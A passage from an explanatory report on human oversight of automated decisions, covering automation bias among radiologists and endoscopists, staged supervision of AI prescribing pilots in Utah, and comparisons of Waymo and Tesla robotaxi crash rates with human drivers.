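3. The person has the authority to overrule the machine, and uses it well.
4. The person's errors are independent of the machine's.

If all four conditions hold, human review can catch most of the software's errors. Suppose software misses 20 of 100 cancers and a radiologist also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the radiologist would catch 16 of the software's 20 misses, leaving four cancers undetected. If both miss the same faint tumours, all 20 could go undetected. Seeing the software's answer may also lead a radiologist to overlook tumours they would have found without it.

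### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

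| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the 12 wrong. The inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

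The gap in the table overstates the harm, because it also includes the help that radiologists got from correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated and that its error rate, 12 in 40, limits what we can infer from the figures about practice. Rarer errors could make the bias weaker, but they could also make it stronger, because people have less reason to doubt a system that is nearly always right.

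In a more recent experiment, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a real software product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the 14 cancers that the software missed. Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers' gaze settled on these images slightly less often, and for less time.

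If software misses 20 of 100 cancers, readers who catch 71% of those leave about six undetected, while readers who catch 39% leave about 12. The software can still be worth using if it helps enough with the other 80, and in the MASAI trial radiologists found more cancers with software support than without it. But multiplying the separate miss rates of the software and the readers underestimates how many cancers they will miss together.

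The Nottingham readers coped better with false alarms. On harmless images that the software had marked, they were right 39% of the time, up from 21% without it. Readers can look more closely at a mark, but they have nothing to check when the software marks nothing. Novices may not benefit similarly. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of scans for bulging arteries in the brain, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without software, but only seven of 30 when it had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

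Laboratory tests may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in a real clinic, where researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but such a test could miss a doctor adopting one wrong idea.

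### Time and attention

Supervisors can also fail by not paying attention. The operator of the Uber car in Tempe was watching a phone. The NTSB blamed Uber as well, partly for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from monitoring a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

Ordinary drivers show the same decline in attention. In 2020, researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on volunteers who drove partially automated cars for a month. Drivers whose cars also steered to stay in the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start.

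Drivers who keep their eyes on the road may still fail to take over in time. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo put 76 people on a test track in cars that drove themselves almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one crashed, although they had seen the obstacle. Many had expected the car to deal with it. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake loses the time needed to take over.

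Doctors usually have more time, but time pressure affects them too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathologists' use of AI, found a rate of clear automation bias of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. However, time pressure did pull participants' answers closer to the software's wrong ones. People can still make mistakes when they have more time, as when a Waymo remote assistant gave one of the company's cars a wrong answer.

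### Do people lose the skill to check?

Recognising an error takes skill, and people may lose a skill they stop practising. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days.

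Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

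The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which is consistent with regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

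With the software switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although chance could explain that difference. Something about the later period may have lowered detection with or without the software, but doctors relying on it too heavily could produce the same pattern. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

A prospective Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

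| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The fall in the Polish study amounts to 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma. In the Norwegian study, the confidence interval for experienced doctors extends only to 24% lower odds, so a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely for them, although the two studies counted different growths. The trainees gained many months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss.

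Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Doctors might pay less attention while they are used to having the software's help, then recover once they stop using it permanently. The temporary loss of attention would still matter in a hospital that uses the software daily and has to manage without it when it breaks down.

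### When people overrule the machine

Letting supervisors override software helps only if they do so selectively. Suppose software gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A supervisor who reverses ten answers at random will, on average, correct one error and create nine, reducing accuracy to 82%. If both kinds of error do equal harm, overriding helps only when more than half of the reversed answers were wrong.

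In a 2023 study of American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, so banning overrides would have made their decisions worse.

Evidence from lending is harder to get because lenders observe repayment only for applicants they approve, a problem known as selective labels. In Karlan and Zinman's South African experiment, staff refused nearly half of the applicants the computer had marked for approval, and nobody knows whether those refusals were right.

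Doctors in Utah have been checking Doctronic's live system, which renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the software's recommended renewals. When they asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the renewals, so the second approved about two thirds of the cases the first had questioned.

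Most of these objections appear to have been unnecessary, but the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had objected, so this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors worked for Doctronic. They judged each renewal on information the software had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about a symptom, they could have missed the same danger.

### Too much trust, too little trust and too many alarms

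Ignoring good advice may be a different problem from following bad advice. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Pedersen and colleagues suggest it as one reason the software did not help the experienced doctors in their study.

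Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alarms because they get too many, most of them false or unimportant. It can affect even staff who think well of the software. In the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, there were 21 to 35 sepsis alerts for each case of sepsis about to develop, and staff who must handle that many will have trouble examining each one carefully. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, but the habit of overriding alerts makes it easier to dismiss one that matters.

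The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Raising the alert threshold reduces alert fatigue but leaves more dangers unmarked, and the Nottingham readers were especially poor at finding unmarked dangers. Warning staff about the software's mistakes may reduce automation bias but increase aversion to the software.

Doctors leave some useful advice from algorithms unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. Aversion to the model's advice is one possible explanation, but some of the doctors may not have known how to question the model effectively.

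### Reading first

One way to keep human judgment independent is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends that radiologists first read each image unaided and record their impression.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI model's opinion before or after giving their own answer. Their randomised trial involved 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on difficult written cases, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored without the model. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher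 than those who answered first.

This is a poor test of whether answering before seeing the model's advice protects people from bad advice, because the model was usually right and the researchers did not deliberately add errors. When the advice is good, people who are swayed by it score better. Answering first probably makes most sense where a wrong suggestion would be both plausible and harmful.

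Doctors in the trial's answer-first group pasted their own conclusions into the chat together with the case. Unexpectedly, the transcripts suggested that these conclusions influenced the model, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case before considering them. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the doctor's answer from the software until the software has given its own.

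### Showing uncertainty and leaving cases to people

Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography experiment, that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. This can help only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If a system reports high confidence when it is wrong, as the chatbots did in every psychiatric emergency they missed, showing that confidence would make its errors more convincing.

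Explanations have a similar weakness. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When clinicians also saw images showing which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

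Software could instead withhold its doubtful answers and leave those decisions to people. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians. Each read descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. When the software withheld a prediction, it displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the predictions that it withheld or should have withheld:

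| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False alarms (needless treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Misses (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought needless treatment back to its normal level but did not reduce misses. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. They may also have concentrated on the diseases with visible predictions. Training might help, since misses rose by only two percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the others. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, which could also explain the difference.

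The experiment gave this remedy an unrealistic advantage because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction. Software in real use can only estimate which of its answers are wrong, so some errors will get through.

### Loosening supervision in stages

Checking every decision indefinitely would waste much of the labour that automation saves, so Utah is reducing supervision as experience accumulates. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which software prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must sign off on each prescription in advance until the software has treated 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician looks through them every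 week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of them once a month.

A late review can limit the effects of a bad prescription but cannot prevent it. Late review is more acceptable here than for most drugs because the software can choose only from eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The pilot also excludes some people at higher risk, including pregnant women, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

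The Doctronic pilot follows a similar schedule for drugs that can do more harm, including psychiatric medicines. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, and called for the programme's suspension. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

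The early stages can rule out only fairly common errors. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If they find none in the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Later, if the software wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would have only about a 41% chance of including any of the five. These figures assume that the physician recognises every error.

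Patient numbers are also a weak reason to relax supervision unless the results are good. The state requires written approval before two other pilots can reduce human oversight. Nolla must report harmful events within 24 hours, and it must also report how often its software and the reviewing doctors agree. A high agreement rate would be more convincing if the doctors had recorded their own choice of treatment before seeing the software's.

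## Comparing machine errors with human errors

A company that wants to remove the human supervisor usually argues that its software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Testing that claim requires deciding which people, mistakes and cases to compare.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires machines and humans to handle comparable cases. The MASAI trial achieved this through random assignment, but car journeys are not randomly assigned. A robotaxi company chooses its own cities and roads, and if its cars never drive in snow, they will look safer than they would under the conditions human drivers face.

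Comparisons of machine and human errors also need to use the same definition of an error. This is hard in lending, because Bhutta and colleagues could see where lenders departed from the software's recommendation, but not whether the lender's decision or the recommendation was right for applicants who got no loan. For cars, the usual measure is a crash, but people and companies report different crashes. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that the police get no report of 60% of human drivers' crashes that only damage property, or of 32% of those that injure someone. Robotaxi companies, however, have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021, including very minor contacts until 2025.

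In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurers' institute IIHS read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human drivers' crashes would therefore make the automated cars look more than four times as bad as they were.

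Comparisons between human and robotaxi crash rates depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the comparable human figure is 3.3.

A fair comparison between automated and human driving also requires crashes of similar severity. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A total that combines these with serious collisions mostly counts minor crashes.

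Finally, the comparison depends on which human drivers are chosen as the benchmark. The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose these drivers have half of all crashes but cover only a tenth of the miles (both figures are invented). Everyone else then crashes 44% less often than average, and a robotaxi that crashes 68% less often than average crashes only 42% less often than they do. The average is the right benchmark for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce today's crashes, while an attentive driver is a better one for judging whether a particular crash was avoidable. But nobody records how many miles attentive, sober people drive, so comparisons with them rely largely on models such as the one Waymo used after the Santa Monica crash.

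### How many miles would be enough?

If harmful events happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−rN). To be 95% confident that a car's rate is below r, its maker needs a run so long that a car with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of completing it without an event:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so N = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to be test-driven to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million miles with one. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which would mean driving 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock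 concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher replied that engineers have evidence from a car's design and testing before it drives anywhere, and that miles on the road add to this evidence. But the researcher agreed that strong claims remain hard to prove, and a change to the car or its use complicates the reasoning further.

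Comparing human and machine rates of common harms takes far less driving than comparing rates of rare ones. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where its cars operate. Fewer than 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that its cars have a lower rate.

### Waymo's record

The newest comparison comes from Waymo. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault and estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of those cities. The comparison excludes freeways. Its method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers.

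| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

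The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rates as exactly known, so they understate the uncertainty. The count of serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo leaves out each case until it has the police report. Three more serious crashes would still leave a reduction of about 90%.

As a check from outside the company, Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, again without freeways. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60 to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The check is only partly independent, since Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions.

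Those descriptions can mislead. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify companies' crash reports, instructing it to rely only on where the vehicles touched. Separate contact data indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how operators word their accounts. The wording may also sway human readers, though it is harder to obscure injuries and airbag deployments, which the reports record in separate fields.

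### Objections to the comparison

Critics say that Waymo has chosen favourable roads. The company responds by giving more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. This makes a large difference. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used police records for the whole urban area, found 1.27. Waymo's figure also includes an allowance for unreported crashes. Its cars' injury crash rate in the city is 90% lower than the human rate by Waymo's method and 76% lower by Teoh and colleagues' method, although the periods differ.

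Matching districts is fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend more on the company's model. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. It reports reductions of 90% and 71%, which differ mainly because its estimate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

The allowance for unreported crashes matters less. Waymo raises the police count of injury crashes by nearly half to make up for the 32% that go unreported. Without this allowance, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures include no such allowance.

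Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, when there is nobody inside to injure. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of this gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside its car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

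Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that new cars full of sensors are being compared with an ageing fleet driven by people, so the result might mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. But that technology mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, and Waymo's largest gains are in other kinds of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had about 404, a 96% reduction, compared with only 48% for front-to-rear injury crashes. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

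Jang's analysis, which doesn't rely on mileage figures, supports the view that automated cars rarely drive into others. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Part of this difference could be due to automated cars braking abruptly and being hit. However, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, though that result could be due to chance.

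David Zipper of MIT, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing its cars with human taxi drivers. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, which may put it at a disadvantage in comparisons, since 41% of its crashes in the institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

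Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers, 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, people would have had about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. An Arizona news report, *Data* (2026), describes a fatal crash involving a Waymo car in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit the back of the car and fell, and another car then struck and killed the motorcyclist. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have at most one fatal crash over Waymo's mileage about 2% of the time and at most two about 6% of the time, so a single fatal crash can decide whether the evidence passes the usual test. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths, saying it has not driven far enough.

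There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile on city streets than average drivers. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), calls them safer "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The comparison does not extend to snow, freeways or other companies' cars.

### Why Tesla's figures are harder to compare

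Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about once every 57,000 miles. Tesla says an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate about four times as high. Another figure for human drivers, one crash every 500,000 miles, would make it more than eight times as high.

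The second benchmark appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Counting vehicles gives about one every 300,000 miles, which reduces the ratio to about five. Police records also omit many minor human crashes. If only three of the 14 robotaxi crashes were serious enough for most people to report, the robotaxis would have been roughly level with human drivers. These figures therefore don't show whether the robotaxis were worse than human drivers, but they don't support a claim that they were better.

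Tesla's own reports have become more detailed. In July, the company cited 380,000 miles without a safety monitor or a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the formula above, that distance rules out only rates higher than one such incident per 127,000 miles.

In October, Tesla reported 3.1 million miles with no employee on board, from January 22 to October 18. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the results beside Tesla's estimates for human drivers:

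| Event | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The last zero provides almost no evidence, because human drivers would probably have had none either. The first zero is weaker than it looks, because Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla therefore left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Waymo's method would include it.

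The human estimate is also uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found 1.42 injury crashes per million human miles in Austin, which gives 4.4 expected crashes over Tesla's distance instead of 9.1. If the human driver made first contact in half of those crashes, the comparable number would be 2.2, and drivers no safer than average would have no such crashes over that distance about 11% of the time. Tesla's record is encouraging, but it covers about a ninetieth of Waymo's distance and does not yet justify the same confidence.

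The two services also drive differently. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports in federal data, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph and no crashes on a highway. Some of these reports involve cars with safety monitors, whose miles are not included in the 3.1 million, so dividing the 43 reports by those miles would give the wrong crash rate.

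Remote human operators made some of the errors. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026) describes collisions after operators took over, including one in which a car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take control, so outsiders cannot calculate their error rate. Waymo says its remote staff advise its cars but do not drive them.

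Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA is looking into claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools. None of the incidents involved a collision or an injury.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Whether machines should replace people depends on how errors are spread as well as on the error rate. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to ten lenders, and every lender wrongly denies 10% of them. In one market the lenders' errors are independent, while in another all ten lenders follow the same model.

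| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People denied at least once | 651 | 100 |
| People denied by all ten | 0 | 100 |

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly deny 10% of the same 1,000 sound borrowers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten deny a given borrower is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, the average error rate is identical, but 100 people cannot get a loan anywhere. A better shared model that wrongly denied only 5% would halve the number of errors but still shut out 50 people.

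Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary algorithms become a moral problem when many decision-makers repeat the same errors. One lender's arbitrary refusal does limited harm if other lenders judge the applicant differently. But when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, an arbitrary mistake can exclude a person from a whole area of life.

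Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing an algorithm can also hurt the decision-makers who use it. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm may do better by adopting a more accurate shared ranking, whatever the other does, yet both can end up with worse hires than if they had judged candidates separately. This happens because a second, independent assessment can find good candidates the first one missed.

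Independent errors also have a drawback, because they give risky borrowers more chances to be approved. If ten lenders each wrongly approve 10% of borrowers who would default, and their errors are independent, a risky borrower who applies to all ten has a 65% chance of getting a loan, compared with 10% if the lenders share a model. Real mortgage markets lie between these extremes. Many lenders share Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software but do not always follow its recommendations. Even lenders with different software read the same credit reports, so a sparse or inaccurate report can count against an applicant everywhere.

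Every car in a robotaxi fleet can have the same fault, whereas one driver's lapse does not make thousands of others repeat it. Shared faults also make a fleet's crash record a less reliable measure of its risk. Suppose a software fault caused 100 serious crashes in a single day, on average once every billion miles. It would add 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, ten times Waymo's reported rate of 0.01, but there would be a 76% chance of seeing no such day in 271 million miles. With this hypothetical fault, the fleet's rate would still be below the human rate of 0.21, but by far less than its record suggests.

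The usual reply to concerns about shared errors is that engineers can correct them in every car at once, while each human driver has to learn separately. Central control also lets a company suspend service before anyone is hurt. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites.

This reply is much stronger for cars than for loans, because a company can correct only the errors it finds. A crash leaves evidence. But because of selective labels, a wrongful denial is usually discovered only if another lender approves the same person and is repaid, which won't happen if every lender uses the same model.

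### After people see an algorithm fail

People may not use a machine even when it makes fewer errors than humans, because of the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015. Participants in their experiments had to stake their pay on either their own forecasts or those of a more accurate statistical model, so their aversion to the model cost them money.

Later work shows that this aversion varies with the circumstances. The same three researchers reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experts gave algorithmic advice less weight, which reduced their accuracy. These experiments mostly concerned numerical estimates,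 so they are weak evidence of how people will react to a car that injures someone.

People can also have a good reason to react more strongly to a machine's error, because a robotaxi's mistake is evidence about every car with the same software, while a driver's mistake is evidence mainly about that driver. This justifies taking a whole fleet off the road after a crash like Cruise's in San Francisco, until engineers know whether the other cars would do the same. Rejecting a different company's cars because of that crash would require evidence that they share the fault. Nor does this reason excuse the participants in the 2015 experiments, who had seen the model's overall record as well as its errors.

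## How errors come to light and whether repairs work

A company's staff may find a software fault by testing the system before release or by monitoring it in use. If they don't, the fault goes uncorrected unless outsiders such as journalists notice it or a person it harms complains.

| Route | Best at finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Failures in situations that testers can stage | Rare events, and faults that appear only in real traffic or with real patients and applicants |
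| Monitoring in use | Events that the system records, and changes in how often they happen | Errors that look like correct decisions in the records |
| Reports by outsiders | Errors in public view | Errors in private files, and patterns spread over many places |
| Complaints by the person affected | Wrong facts about that person | Errors that the person cannot recognise or benefits from |

Only testing before release can catch an error before the public is exposed to it. But if a company stages 300 encounters between its car and a stopped school bus, and the car behaves correctly every time, the formula used earlier for test miles shows with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than 1% of the time. A fleet that meets 10,000 stopped buses a month (an invented figure) could still fail close to 100 times a month.

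Monitoring covers far more cases, under real conditions, but software rarely records its mistakes as mistakes. When software that reads mammograms misses a tumour, it stores a low score, just as it does for a healthy woman. Outsiders can spot errors that happen where they can see them.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, is extended. On September 22, 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed an empty Waymo robotaxi passing a stopped school bus. The robotaxi came out of a side street towards the bus and halted, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

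The video led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. The opening record, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), lists one incident, which the agency learned of from the media, and no reports from Waymo or complaints to the agency. Robotaxi companies have to report crashes, but this car didn't hit anyone. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

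The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district in Texas to review video from its 519 buses, all of which have cameras that record illegal passing. By November 20 the district had found 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a district police official who said that none of the bus drivers had reported them. A driver who sees one car go past has no reason to suspect a fault in a whole fleet. The district found the pattern because it had recordings and a reason to search them for Waymo's cars.

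Waymo had also noticed a problem, which it describes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall report it filed with NHTSA. The company had designed its cars not to obstruct certain vehicles, including public and school buses. The problem began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

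The fault arose when an old feature interacted with a new prediction method, so testing each one separately could easily have missed it. Waymo's monitoring detected an event on September 22, the date of the Atlanta video, but the company does not say they were the same event. In October, its engineers traced the cause while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. It is unclear whether they began before or after the video became public. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident.

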